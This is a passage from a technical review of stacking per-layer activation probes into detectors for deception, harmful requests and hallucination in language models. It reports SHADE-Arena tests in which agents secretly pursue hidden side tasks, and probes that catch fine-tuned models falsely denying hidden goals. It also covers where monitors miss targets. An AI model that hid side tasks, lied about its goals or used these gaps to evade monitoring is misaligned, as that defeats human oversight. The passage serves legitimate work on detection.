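In Bansal and Pepe's version of this case, each of two markers reveals a different 15% of patients, and the remaining 70% look healthy on both. At a false positive rate of 5%, one marker detects 18% of patients, a linear combination 24% and the best possible rule 29%. The gains are smaller than in the table because no combination can find patients who look healthy on both markers. Similarly, combining layers cannot find targets that leave no readable trace at any layer.

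Different types of deception seem to need different detectors. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* compared the best single probe with a choice of the best probe for each type of deception. The single probe improved on the baseline by 0.032 AUROC and the matched probes by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic, because the probes were chosen after seeing the results, and a combiner would have to work without being told the type. The probes also differed mainly in the instructions used to create their training data, so the result supports combining different detectors but is weak evidence that probes at different layers would complement each other. Bajwa and Poesio provide more direct evidence for using different layers. They found that deception, sycophancy and high stakes were each easiest to detect at a different layer, although those are three separate tasks.

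Agreement between layers can also be informative. Bansal and Pepe consider two markers, each with an AUROC of 0.7, that are uncorrelated in healthy people but have a correlation of 0.8 in patients. The best rule then catches 40% of patients at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 28% if the markers are uncorrelated in both groups. It flags people with two high values and tends to clear those with only one. Here too, a linear combiner misses much of the gain. If the second marker is useless alone, a linear combination fitted by logistic regression can do worse than the first marker by itself.

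### What theory guarantees

All these calculations assume the best possible weights, whereas a real combiner has to estimate them. The Super Learner guarantee covers this estimation. van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard (2007), in *Super Learner*, derive it from an earlier result about choosing one of K candidates by cross-validation. Call a candidate's excess error the amount by which its mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. Then, for any λ > 0,

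expected excess error of the chosen candidate ≤ (1 + 2λ) × expected excess error of the best candidate + 2C(λ)·(1 + log K)/(n·p),

where n is the number of examples, p is the share held out and C(λ) is a constant that depends on λ. The last term is the price of not knowing which candidate is best. It shrinks as the data grow, and it increases only slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 10 layers to 60 raises 1 + log K from 3.3 to 5.1.

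For stacking, the candidates are all the settings of the combiner's weights on a fine grid, rather than the individual layers. The bound has the same form, with a last term proportional to V·log(n)/n for V folds. One setting gives the best layer a weight of 1 and the others 0, so the guarantee covers the best single layer as well as the best weighted combination.

The bound's constant has no stated value, so a builder can't use the bound to work out whether 500 examples are enough. The bound also applies to squared error, which a combiner can lower by making its scores better calibrated, without getting better at ranking targets above ordinary inputs.

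Van der Laan and colleagues used stacking to combine up to six regression algorithms, and the gain ranged from nothing to a halving of the error. On data from 442 diabetes patients, stacking only matched the best algorithm. On 740 samples of HIV, it cut the error by 13%. In a simulation with 200 training examples, the best algorithm had 43% of the error of ordinary linear regression, and stacking had 22%. Three of the six algorithms in that simulation were similar linear methods with almost equal errors, yet they got weights of −0.73, −0.92 and 0.61. The authors warn against ranking algorithms by such unstable weights. The combination still predicted well on 5,000 new examples from the same distribution as the training data.

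*Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* (Chen, Klusowski and Tan, 2023) covers a narrower setting, nested linear regressions, where each model contains all the terms of the previous one and adds more. If each model adds at least three dimensions, stacking has a strictly lower expected squared error than the single model chosen by standard criteria. The advantage tends to be larger when there is little data or the signal is weak.

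Stacking's improvement over the best single model comes almost entirely from shrinkage. Each model's prediction is the previous model's prediction plus a correction. Selecting one model keeps every correction up to that model in full and drops the rest. The version of stacking analysed keeps the same corrections but multiplies each by a factor below 1, with smaller factors for later corrections. This makes the prediction less sensitive to noise in the training data.

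Per-layer detectors don't fit this setting well. A probe on layer 20 doesn't have access to everything that a probe on layer 10 could use, so the models aren't nested. Shrinkage may also do nothing for a detector's AUROC, since multiplying all of its scores by 0.9 can reduce squared error but leaves their order unchanged. The theorem gives some reason to expect better-calibrated scores from stacking, but it doesn't imply that stacking will catch more targets at a given false positive rate. Chen and colleagues think that shrinkage can't be the only benefit when the models aren't nested, and suggest that different models may capture different details of the data.

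### Selecting the best layer as a rival

Selecting the best layer by cross-validation also has a guarantee, given by the first bound above. Stacking is therefore worth using only if the best combination outperforms the best layer by more than the performance lost through error in estimating the weights.

Dzeroski and Zenko (2004) examined this question in *Is Combining Classifiers with Stacking Better than Selecting the Best One?*. An earlier conference version, *Is combining classifiers better than selecting the best one?*, found that several of the leading stacking methods performed "(at best) comparably" to selection by cross-validation. In Zenko's thesis, *Izboljšave metode skladanja klasifikatorjev*, the best existing method does only slightly better than selection. These results temper Wolpert's expectation of large gains. The classifiers came from different algorithms, which is closer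 to what Wolpert recommended than a set of similar probes.

However, the conference paper also reports a stacking method that clearly outperformed both selection and the earlier methods. It changed only the second stage, using multi-response model trees, which are decision trees with a linear regression at each leaf. The base classifiers' outputs must therefore have contained useful information that the earlier combiners did not extract. If a stacked layer detector only matches its best layer, the combiner may likewise be the cause, or the other layers may have nothing to add.

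## Choosing the layers and building the base detectors

A combiner can only use what the base detectors pass to it. Before training the combiner, a builder has to choose which layers to read, what kind of detector to fit at each layer, and how to make the scores comparable.

### How accuracy changes with depth

The obvious way to compare layers is to fit the same probe at each one. Wu and Wei (2026) did this in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* for seven Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 100,000 labelled examples to train probes on the last token to tell false statements from true ones. AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.60 at the first layer, peaked 64% to 80% of the way through the network, and then declined. At the last layer, it was 0.084 below the peak in the smallest model and 0.018 below in the largest, so using the last layer by default lowers AUROC more in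 small models.

The best layer is different for other targets. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that an 80-layer Llama model distinguishes tests from real use. They trained probes on six datasets at every layer. For four datasets, the best probe was at layer 23 or 24, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.83. For another, it was at layer 71 and reached only 0.64. These probes learned from different data, so the gap between them is not due to depth alone.

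The best layer also varies between models. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) is about detecting answers that a model takes from memory instead of from the documents it was given. Layer 28 was the best in Llama-3.1-8B, with an AUROC of 0.75, and the worst in Mistral-7B, with 0.27, although both models have 32 layers. The table lists these results alongside those of Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros on self-harm and of Bajwa and Poesio on deception, sycophancy and high stakes.

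| Target | Language models | Depth of the best single layer |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | seven Qwen2.5 models | 64–80% |
| Self-harm posts | four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | 96–100% |
| Deception, sycophancy, high stakes | one 32-layer model | 38%, 59%, 63% |
| Signs of a test | Llama-3.3-70B | about 30% for four of six training sets |
| Answers from memory | four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters | 13–88%, depending on the model |

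Some of this variation may come from the type of probe. In one of the models that Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros studied, the average activations of self-harm posts and other posts were furthest apart, relative to their spread, at layer 14 of 28, but the AUROC of a logistic regression probe kept rising until layer 27. A probe that uses only the difference between the two averages would therefore favour the middle of the network, while logistic regression would favour the end. The safest choice is to search for layers using the same type of detector as the finished system. Bajwa and Poesio instead search all 32 layers with a difference-of-averages probe, which is quick to compute, and use logistic regression as a check.

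Changing the layer does not fix a probe that has learned the wrong thing. *False Sense of Security* (2025) compares probes for malicious requests at the first, middle and last layers of a small Gemma model. The probes scored 94% to 99.7% on familiar data but only 24% to 38% on new data, where the middle layer did best. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports a clearer advantage for the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, where probes recognised most of 100 unfamiliar harmful prompts. Probes near both ends tended to classify such prompts as safe.

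### Selecting layers on held-out data

The layer that scores best out of many does so partly by luck, so its measured accuracy is slightly too high. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports the size of this effect for probes at twelve evenly spaced layers. With three folds of data, the careful method picks the layer that does best on two folds and records its accuracy on the third. Reporting the highest average over all three folds instead gave accuracies 0.001 to 0.019 higher. This difference is small, but stacking often improves on the best layer by no more than this. Nguyen and colleagues chose their layers on the same dataset for which they report AUROC, so their figures are probably a little high.

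Bajwa and Poesio choose the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC, using only training data. Their examples come in matched pairs, and they keep both members of a pair in the same fold. Otherwise a probe could be trained on one member and tested on the other, which would make the test unfairly easy.

### Every layer or a spaced subset

The argument for skipping layers is that adjacent layers are very similar. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) measures this with centred kernel alignment, which compares how two layers arrange the same set of inputs and ranges from 0 to 1. In three Pythia models with 6, 12 and 24 layers, the similarity of adjacent layers was 0.86 to 0.94. The paper also computes an effective depth, which would equal the number of layers if they were all unrelated. It was 1.23, 1.34 and 1.46 for the three models, respectively.

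These figures overstate how redundant the layers are for detectors. Each activation contains the sum of everything the earlier layers added, so two activations can look alike even when the later layer has added something new. A probe can ignore the shared part and use only what the later layer added. The paper's simulations show that effective depth can stay low even when the additions are diverse.

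*The Attribution Blind Spot* tests this more directly by fitting a logistic regression to features from many layers and then removing one layer at a time. No removal lowered AUROC by more than 0.006, and removing one layer that was strong by itself raised it by 0.060. This agrees with Hazenoot and colleagues' finding that their layer scores were highly correlated. Neither result gives the correlation between two particular layers, but a builder can compute it from the out-of-fold scores. The builder has to do this separately for targets and ordinary inputs, because any two detectors that work at all will be correlated when the classes are mixed.

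The best evidence for using every layer comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where a single probe reads the concatenated activations of Claude Sonnet 4. The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get around a model's safeguards. With all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and probes with fewer layers consistently did worse. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, such a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

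However, a probe on all layers needs a lot of labelled data to outperform a probe on one layer. Wu and Wei compared the same design with a last-token probe on one layer. With 32 labels, the one-layer probe led by up to 0.28 AUROC. The all-layer probe overtook it at 10,000 labels in the three largest models and at about 32,000 in the four smaller ones. With a million labels, the all-layer probe led by 0.08 in the smallest model but by less than 0.005 in the two largest. Not all of the difference is due to layers, since the all-layer probe also uses every token.

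Stacking should need fewer labels than this to benefit from extra layers, because it fits fewer weights at a time. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the all-layer probe has 100,352 weights to fit together, while each base detector has 3,584 and a linear combiner has 28. Neither paper tests stacking, so the number of labels at which it starts to benefit from extra layers is unknown.

With a few hundred or a few thousand labels, a reasonable starting point is six to twelve layers, evenly spaced from about 30% of the depth to the last layer, which is included because some targets are easiest to detect there. Beyond about ten highly correlated layers, adding more barely improves AUROC. A spaced subset also needs less storage and compute. For 10,000 texts and an 80-layer model with activations of 8,192 numbers, storing one vector per layer takes about 13 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and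 five-fold stacking requires fitting 480 detectors. Using six layers reduces this to about 1 gigabyte and 36 detectors. With tens of thousands of labels, it is worth testing every layer as well.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) describes another option, LayerMix, which uses cross-validation to choose a band of layers and averages their probes' scores with equal weight. This avoids weak layers far from the peak, but the layers in a narrow band are likely to be the most correlated. A wide spread of layers can pick up patterns that a band would miss, such as the one in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, where the score for harmful prompts rises steadily through the network while the score for harmless ones stays flat or goes up and down.

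### Probes and distance scores

A supervised probe needs labelled targets, and a linear one is usually enough. When Wu and Wei replaced their linear probe with a small neural network with 256 hidden units, AUROC changed by an average of −0.001 across 13 models and a million labels. Nonlinear detectors can help in other settings. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) used a nonlinear method to detect invented facts in texts from public benchmarks, based on a Llama model's activations as it processed them. On question answering, the method's best single layer was slightly less accurate than logistic regression's, at 91.6% against 92.8%. When they reused the directions learned on question answering to check more general responses, the nonlinear method was more accurate, at 82.0% against 71.0%.

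A distance score needs only ordinary data. The best-known version is the Mahalanobis score of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. At a given layer of an image classifier, the score of a picture x is

M(x) = max_c [ −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ].

Here f(x) is the layer's activation, averaged over all positions in the picture, and μ_c is the mean activation of the training pictures in class c. The covariance matrix Σ describes how activations vary around their class means and is the same for all classes. Σ⁻¹ is its inverse, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The expression after the minus sign is a squared distance, and the maximum picks the closest class. The score is 0 for a picture exactly at a class mean and becomes more negative as the picture gets more unusual.

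The covariance matrix gives a deviation more weight in directions where ordinary pictures vary little. Suppose an activation has two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 4 and 0.25. A picture that is 2 away from the mean in only the first number scores −2²/4 = −1, while one that is 2 away in only the second scores −2²/0.25 = −16.

If labelled targets are available, the same distance can be used to build a probe. The probe's score is the squared distance to the average ordinary input minus the squared distance to the average target, with the same Σ for both. The squared terms in the activation cancel, which leaves a weighted sum of its numbers. This is linear discriminant analysis, which *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* applies at each layer. The probe depends only on the direction that separates the two groups, while the Mahalanobis score rises with unusual values in any direction. The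 Mahalanobis score can therefore flag a new kind of attack, but also a harmless text on an unfamiliar subject.

Distance scores are harder to use with wide layers. For activations of 4,096 numbers, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and inverting it without adjustment requires more than 4,096 examples. Lee and colleagues' averaged activations were much smaller, with 512 numbers near the end of one network.

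Ma and colleagues proposed another distance-based score, local intrinsic dimensionality, for detecting adversarial examples. It uses the distances from an activation to its nearest neighbours among ordinary activations to estimate how many directions the data fill around that point. Doubling the search radius doubles the number of neighbours if the data are locally one-dimensional, and multiplies it by eight if they are three-dimensional. Adversarial examples tend to get higher estimates than ordinary inputs. Lee and colleagues computed this score and the Mahalanobis score at several depths, then used logistic regression to combine each score's values across depths. The Mahalanobis score did better in most of their comparisons. For one attack on a 34-layer image classifier, its AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.82 for local intrinsic dimensionality.

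### What Lee and colleagues found

Lee and colleagues computed a score at the end of each block of layers. The most useful block depended on the kind of abnormal input. Early blocks often did better than the last one on pictures of scenes, a mixed set of objects and one type of adversarial example. They therefore used a weighted sum of the scores from all blocks, with weights set by logistic regression.

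In the main example, the network was trained to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the abnormal inputs were photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The table shows the share of SVHN pictures detected when the system accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. For the second row, the system first changes each pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the Mahalanobis score, which makes the two kinds of picture easier to tell apart.

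| | Last layer only | All blocks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Without pre-processing | 54.5% | 91.5% |
| With pre-processing | 92.3% | 96.4% |

Combining the blocks added 37 percentage points to the weak detector but only 4 to the strong one. A ceiling effect doesn't fully explain the difference, because the share of SVHN pictures missed fell by about four fifths for the weak detector and by about half for the strong one. Both baselines use the last layer rather than the best single block, so part of the gain may come from including a better layer rather than from combining layers.

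Beaglehole and colleagues found similar results for checking general responses. Combining layers raised the accuracy of logistic regression from 71.0% to 81.8%, but raised the accuracy of the stronger nonlinear method only from 82.0% to 83.7%. On another dataset, with only 50 test queries, the best single layer reached 70.2% and the best combination reached 66.7%, but this gap is well within the variation between random splits.

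Lee and colleagues' main results also depend on having examples of the target. For each pair of datasets, they set aside 1,000 pictures from both and trained the weights on these by nested cross-validation. They therefore used SVHN pictures to train the weights for detecting SVHN, although the Mahalanobis scores can be computed without any. They estimated the class means and covariances from the network's training data, so every validation picture was already held out and the base detectors did not have to be fitted in folds.

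They also tried replacing the abnormal validation pictures with adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 pictures. Detection of SVHN then fell from 96.4% to 75.8%, while detection of pictures of scenes fell only from 98.9% to 98.1%. They also used the new validation set to choose the size of the pixel changes, so the layer weights may not account for the whole drop. A builder with no examples of the target can average the layers' scores instead of learning weights, provided the scores are on a common scale.

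### Putting scores on a common scale

Mahalanobis scores from different layers are usually not on the same scale. If activations are Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary input from its class mean averages p for a layer with p activations, with a standard deviation of √(2p). That gives 64 ± 11 for a layer with 64 activations and 512 ± 32 for one with 512. In a plain average, the wider layer would have about three times as much influence simply because it is wider.

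Probes have a similar problem because activations differ in size between layers. Regularisation, which penalises large weights to limit overfitting, is stricter for a layer with small activations, since its probe needs larger weights to produce the same score. Hollinsworth and colleagues divide the activations at each layer by their typical size (the root mean square) before fitting the probe. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) standardises every number in the activation by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both constants come from the training split, so the test data do not influence the probe.

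The same operation works for the scores. Subtracting the mean score of ordinary inputs and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores puts every layer on the same scale, so a score of 3 always means three standard deviations above the mean. The mean and standard deviation should come from out-of-fold scores. An alternative is to replace each score with the percentage of ordinary inputs that score lower. This handles skewed scores well, but it can't distinguish between inputs that score above every ordinary example.

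A logistic regression probe can output either a weighted sum, called a logit, or the probability that the sigmoid function gives for that logit. The choice can change the result when layers disagree. Suppose three layers give logits of 8, −2 and −2. Their average is 1.33, or a probability of 0.79, so the system flags the input at a threshold of 0.5. The corresponding probabilities are 0.9997, 0.12 and 0.12, which average 0.41, so the system doesn't flag the input if it averages those instead. Averaging probabilities limits the influence of one layer with an extreme logit, which helps if that layer is wrong but hurts if it is the only one that can detect the target. Hollinsworth and colleagues average probabilities. *Constitutional Classifiers++* averages logits, though its two scores come from a probe and a separate classifier.

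A detector can also pass several numbers to the combiner. Beaglehole and colleagues let each layer contribute its activation's positions along several learned directions, which preserves more information but gives the combiner more weights to fit.

Rescaling a layer's scores doesn't affect a combiner that uses logistic regression without regularisation, because dividing the scores by ten just makes the layer's weight ten times larger. Rescaling does affect averages, regularised regressions and distance-based combiners. Even with logistic regression, a layer's detectors fitted on different folds need to share a scale, since their scores end up in the same column. Comparing the mean and spread of ordinary scores between folds is a quick way to check that they do.

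## Choosing the combiner

Once the layer scores are on a common scale, the builder has to choose a rule that combines them into one decision score. The simplest rules need no training but can't correct for a weak layer. Training a rule flexible enough to represent almost any pattern of scores takes many more labelled examples.

### Six combiners

The table lists six combiners, roughly from least to most flexible, for a system with one score from each of 32 layers. In the table, zₖ is the score from layer k, z is the list of all 32 scores, and σ is the sigmoid function.

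| Combiner | Rule | Fitted numbers | What it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed average | (z₁ + … + z₃₂) / 32 | 0 | every layer counts equally |
| Non-negative weighted sum | Σ wₖzₖ, with every wₖ ≥ 0 | 32 | some layers count more, others not at all |
| Regularised logistic regression | σ(b + Σ wₖzₖ), with a penalty on large weights | 33 | as above, and subtracting one layer from another |
| Kernel support vector machine | b + Σᵢ cᵢ·exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²), summed over training examples zᵢ | up to 1,001 | smooth boundaries of any shape |
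| Small neural network | σ(c + Σⱼ vⱼ·max(0, bⱼ + Σₖ wⱼₖzₖ)) | 545 | layers whose effect depends on other layers |
| Boosted trees | sum of the outputs of many small decision trees | about 2,200 | "if this layer is high and that one is low" |

The counts are based on 1,000 training examples for the support vector machine, 16 hidden units for the network and 100 trees. Each tree applies up to three yes-or-no tests in a row, which takes 22 numbers: a layer and a cut-off for each of seven tests, and eight possible outputs. The counts leave out the final threshold and the settings the builder chooses by cross-validation, such as γ or the strength of a penalty.

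The combiner has more weights to fit when each detector outputs several class scores. With three classes, detectors on 32 layers produce 96 scores, so a linear combiner that uses them all needs 96 weights per class. Ting and Witten report comparable accuracy from a smaller version that scores each class using only the base models' probabilities for that class. Here, that version would need 32 weights per class.

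### Averages and non-negative weights

A fixed average can't overfit, but weak layers hurt it more when the base models differ more in accuracy. Ting and Witten combined a decision tree, a naive Bayes classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier on ten datasets. On the Vowel dataset, their error rates were 22.7%, 51.0% and 2.6% respectively. A majority vote had an error rate of 13.0%, while a linear combiner that gave nearly all the weight to the nearest-neighbour classifier got 2.5%. On datasets where the three classifiers were about equally good, the vote usually did about as well as the linear combiner.

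Ting and Witten cite Leo Breiman's result that averaging the classifiers' probabilities has almost the same error rate as voting. Averaging is therefore a reasonable choice for middle and late layers, whose probes often perform similarly, but a worse one if the set includes very early layers.

A non-negative weighted sum can drop a poor layer by setting its weight to zero, and a more suspicious score at one layer never makes the final score less suspicious. However, it can't subtract one layer from another. In the earlier example of two layers with a correlation of 0.95, it would use only the stronger layer and reach an AUROC of 0.856, compared with 0.880 for a combiner that subtracts. But if the correlation among new inputs fell to 0.8, it would still reach 0.856, while the subtracting combiner would drop to 0.802.

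Breiman introduced this constraint in *Stacked Regressions* (1996). He fitted the weights by least squares on cross-validated predictions, and tested the method on regression trees of different sizes and, in a simulation, on two kinds of linear regression. Ting and Witten, summarising his results, say the constraint was crucial to guaranteeing that the combination would beat the best single predictor. Chen and colleagues keep the constraint in their version of the method and add a regularisation term.

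Ting and Witten then tested whether classification needs the constraint too. On nine of their ten datasets, removing it changed the error rate by no more than 0.1 percentage points. On the tenth, which had only 368 examples, the error rate rose from 15.2% to 15.8%, well within sampling error. They still recommend the constraint because it makes the weights easier to interpret. However, they combined only three classifiers of very different types. With thirty-two similar layer scores, there is much more room for large weights of opposite sign that nearly cancel. The constraint is therefore more likely to matter for layers, and it is a sensible default with a few hundred labelled examples.

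### One input through a logistic combiner

Logistic regression allows negative weights and outputs a probability. In this example with invented numbers, a combiner detects harmful requests using scores from four layers. Each score is measured in standard deviations above the average for ordinary inputs, and the combiner has learned the weights below and a bias of −2.5.

| Layer | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
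|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.80 |
| 24 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

The products add up to 3.40. Adding the bias gives a logit of 0.90, and the sigmoid function turns this into a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻⁰·⁹) = 0.71. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the system flags the request.

If the detector at layer 16 mistakenly outputs −1.0 instead of 2.0, the logit falls by 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 to −1.8, the probability falls to 0.14, and the system misses the request even though the other three layers have not changed. The same error at layer 8 would lower the logit by only 0.9 and the probability to 0.5. A plain average would fall from 1.25 to 0.5 in both cases. Learned weights therefore protect against errors in layers that were unreliable in training, but make the system more dependent on the layers that were reliable.

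An error can also cause a false alarm. If an ordinary request scores 0 at three layers and 8 at layer 16, the logit is 4.7 and the probability is 0.99. Capping every score at 3 would reduce the probability to 0.55.

The probability is correct only for the mix of inputs in the training data. If half the training examples were harmful but only one request in a thousand is harmful in use, the bias should be lower by ln 999, or about 6.9. The example's probability then falls from 0.71 to about 0.002. This correction leaves AUROC unchanged, but a threshold of 0.5 would flag almost nothing. The builder should choose the threshold by its false positive rate instead.

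### Why even a linear combiner needs a penalty

Suppose two layers give identical scores on the training data. Weights of 1 and 1 then produce the same output as weights of 10 and −8, so both pairs fit the training data equally well. If the two layers later differ slightly, the second combiner will greatly magnify the difference. Real layers are not identical, but they are often similar enough to cause the same problem. Merz and Pazzani, in *Combining Neural Network Regression Estimates with Regularized Linear Weights*, treat such redundancy as a problem that any method for combining models must address.

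Regularisation solves this by penalising large weights. An L2 penalty, or ridge, is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This sum is 2 for the weights 1 and 1, and 164 for 10 and −8, so ridge strongly favours the first pair. An L1 penalty, or lasso, is proportional to the sum of the absolute values, which is 2 for the first pair and 18 for the second. This sum is also 2 for the weights 2 and 0, so the lasso doesn't favour sharing the weight between similar layers, and it often keeps one layer and drops the other. The elastic net uses both penalties.

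Reid and Grudic (2009), in *Regularized Linear Models in Stacked Generalization*, tested all three penalties. They found that a linear combiner, which earlier researchers had chosen to avoid overfitting, still needed regularisation to reduce overfitting and improve accuracy. They were interested in collections of a thousand or more base classifiers, so the benefit may be smaller with 32 layers. The benefit also depends on the number of labels, since 33 fitted numbers are much more likely to overfit 200 examples than 100,000.

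L2 is usually the better starting point because it spreads the weight over similar layers, which limits the effect of any single detector's errors. L1 is useful if the aim is to find a few layers and stop computing the rest. Even a very strong L2 penalty leaves a usable detector. If the scores are standardised, all the weights shrink towards zero, but their ratios approach the ratios of the layers' separations. The combiner then ranks inputs by a weighted average that ignores the correlations between layers.

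### Combiners that are not linear

A linear combiner can't represent "flag if either layer is high", the rule that did best in the earlier example with two kinds of target. A tree or a small network can learn this rule from examples. A builder who already expects it to apply can instead use the highest layer score, which requires no fitting.

The maximum works less well with many layers because each one adds another chance of a false alarm. Keeping the false positive rate at 5% requires a threshold of about 1.95 standard deviations for two uncorrelated layers and 2.95 for 32. A target with a separation of 3 at only one of the 32 layers has a 54% chance of being flagged. Correlation between layers reduces this effect.

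A kernel support vector machine compares the input's scores with those of stored training examples. Each example's influence fades with distance, so far from all of them the output returns to the constant b. This is useful in Deep Neural Rejection, which uses such a combiner and rejects inputs when its output is low. It can be dangerous in a system that flags high outputs, because an input that is far more suspicious at every layer than any training example is also far from all of them, and the system may let it through.

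Trees approximate a smooth sum in steps. A single tree with eight leaves can give only eight different scores, which makes it hard to set a threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. Boosting reduces this problem by adding up many trees, but it fits many more parameters. Small networks give smooth scores, though these depend on the random starting weights.

### Passing on scores or decisions

If a base detector applied its own threshold and passed on only "yes" or "no", the combiner would receive the same input for scores of 0.51 and 0.99. An average of 32 such answers can take only 33 values.

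Ting and Witten tested four combiners with both kinds of input and compared each with the best single model, chosen by cross-validation. The table shows the number of datasets, out of ten, on which the combiner had a lower or higher error rate than that model; the rest were ties.

| Combiner | Given decisions: lower, higher | Given confidences: lower, higher |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, one per class | 5, 2 | 9, 0 |
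| Nearest neighbours | 5, 4 | 6, 4 |
| Naive Bayes | 7, 2 | 4, 6 |
| Decision tree | 5, 3 | 3, 7 |

Confidences helped the linear combiner most. They made the decision tree worse, which Ting and Witten attribute to how it splits continuous numbers into ranges and models interactions between them. They think a combiner should simply add up the evidence from the confidences. Naive Bayes wrongly assumes that the base models' outputs are independent within each class, and a nearest-neighbour combiner can treat two quite different sets of confidences as similar. A neural network did as well as the linear combiner on the text-to-phoneme task, but took 4,790 seconds to train instead of 2.9.

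The flexible combiners did less harm with more data. On the smallest training sets, with 200 examples, the decision tree had an error rate of 41.7%, compared with 32.8% for the best single model. On the largest dataset, with 20,000 examples, all four combiners beat the best single model when given confidences, but the linear one was still the best. Ting and Witten used single trees, so their results are weak evidence about boosted trees. The results are consistent with the later success of Dzeroski and Zenko's model trees, which are partly linear.

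The evidence favours giving the combiner each detector's score and starting with a regularised linear model. With several thousand labels, a small network or boosted trees are also worth testing.

### Reading all the layers together

All of these combiners take only the detectors' scores as input. Joint readers, such as the all-layer probes described earlier, have no separate base detectors and take the activations of several layers directly, so they can use information that separate detectors discard. Suppose layer 10 contains a number a that has a standard deviation of 3 and is unrelated to the label. Layer 20 contains b = a + s, where s has a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0 for ordinary inputs and 2 for targets. A joint reader can compute b − a, which has an AUROC of 0.92, while a detector that reads only b gets 0.67. Stacking doesn't recover the difference, because the layer 10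 detector is trained only to predict the label, and a doesn't help with that. The detector's weights are therefore mostly noise and change from fold to fold, so its score doesn't give the combiner a consistent measure of a to subtract.

Wu and Wei's experiments showed that joint readers can need far more labelled data than a combiner of scores. A combiner of scores also makes it easy to see which layer caused an alarm, and to replace one detector without retraining the others.

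### Four probes for detecting deception

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two averages of separate probes with two joint readers. All four use the same six layers. The first average is the one described earlier, which uses six linear probes. The second replaces each linear probe with a small network with 256 hidden units. Neither average has fitted layer weights.

The third, the covariance probe, joins the six layers' activations at each token and reduces them to 64 numbers. Its score depends on the averages of these numbers over the tokens and on how they vary together. The fourth, the axial probe, is a small transformer with four blocks. Each block moves information first between tokens and then between layers.

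The researchers trained the probes on about 153,000 transcripts with and without false statements. One test used SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office and computing tasks. In half the runs, the AI agent had instructions to pursue a hidden side task as well as the user's request. After each step, the researchers added a question about whether the agent had done anything beyond the request, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". A good probe should give high scores to every step from the start of the side task onwards.

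The table gives the results for Kimi K3 and Nemotron-3 Ultra, two open-weight large language models. The last two columns show the share of side-task steps caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Probe | Fitted numbers (Kimi K3) | AUROC (Kimi K3) | Caught (Kimi K3) | Caught (Nemotron-3 Ultra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged | 43,014 | 0.89 | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| Small network, averaged | 11.0 million | 0.94 | 30.5% | 39.2% |
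| Covariance, joint | 5.5 million | 0.98 | 64.5% | 29.1% |
| Axial, joint | 8.1 million | 0.98 | 61.2% | 29.9% |

On Kimi K3, the joint readers caught about four times as many steps as the linear average. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the linear average did best. The AUROCs of the four probes were within 0.05 of one another on all the larger models except Kimi K3. In another test, eight fine-tuned models denied having a hidden goal, and the probes had to tell true denials from false ones. The median AUROCs were 0.90 for the linear average and the covariance probe, 0.89 for the small networks and 0.91 for the axial probe.

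Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend the joint readers because they are clearly better in some settings. The large gap on Kimi K3 also appeared in a second set of agent tasks, BashArena. There, the joint readers had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 and the averages had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.85, whichever of three questions the researchers added.

It is unclear how much of this gap comes from reading the layers together, because the joint readers also use every token of the last user message and the model's reply, while the averaged probes use only one token. A fairer test would restrict the joint readers to that token, as in the earlier design CLAP, which applies a transformer across the layers at a single position. The small networks were also at a disadvantage on Kimi K3 because the researchers had chosen the networks' training settings on a different model. Better settings raised the single-layer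 networks' average validation AUROC from 0.917 to 0.946.

The comparison also leaves out stacking. A logistic combiner on the same six scores would add only seven fitted parameters. It might close part of the gap if some layers were much better than others, but it couldn't recover information from tokens that the base probes don't use.

### One classifier or two stages

*Beyond Surface Cues* (Kim and Lee, 2026) compares joint and two-stage designs more directly, although it groups features by linguistic level rather than network layer. Kim and Lee wanted to distinguish Korean text written by humans from Korean text that a language model had written or revised. They measured 47 features of each text, such as spacing, comma use and levels of politeness, drawn from five linguistic levels: phonology, morphology, syntax, semantics and pragmatics. In the two-stage design, one logistic regression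 per linguistic level estimates the probability that a language model was involved, and another, trained on out-of-fold scores, combines the five probabilities. The joint design is a single logistic regression on all 47 features.

The single classifier was slightly better on clean text, with an average AUROC of 0.822 against 0.811 for the two-stage design. Kim and Lee then added typing errors only to the language models' essays, as someone trying to avoid detection might.

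| Rate of typing errors | Fully generated: single | Fully generated: two-stage | Revised: single | Revised: two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.931 | 0.912 | 0.876 | 0.851 |
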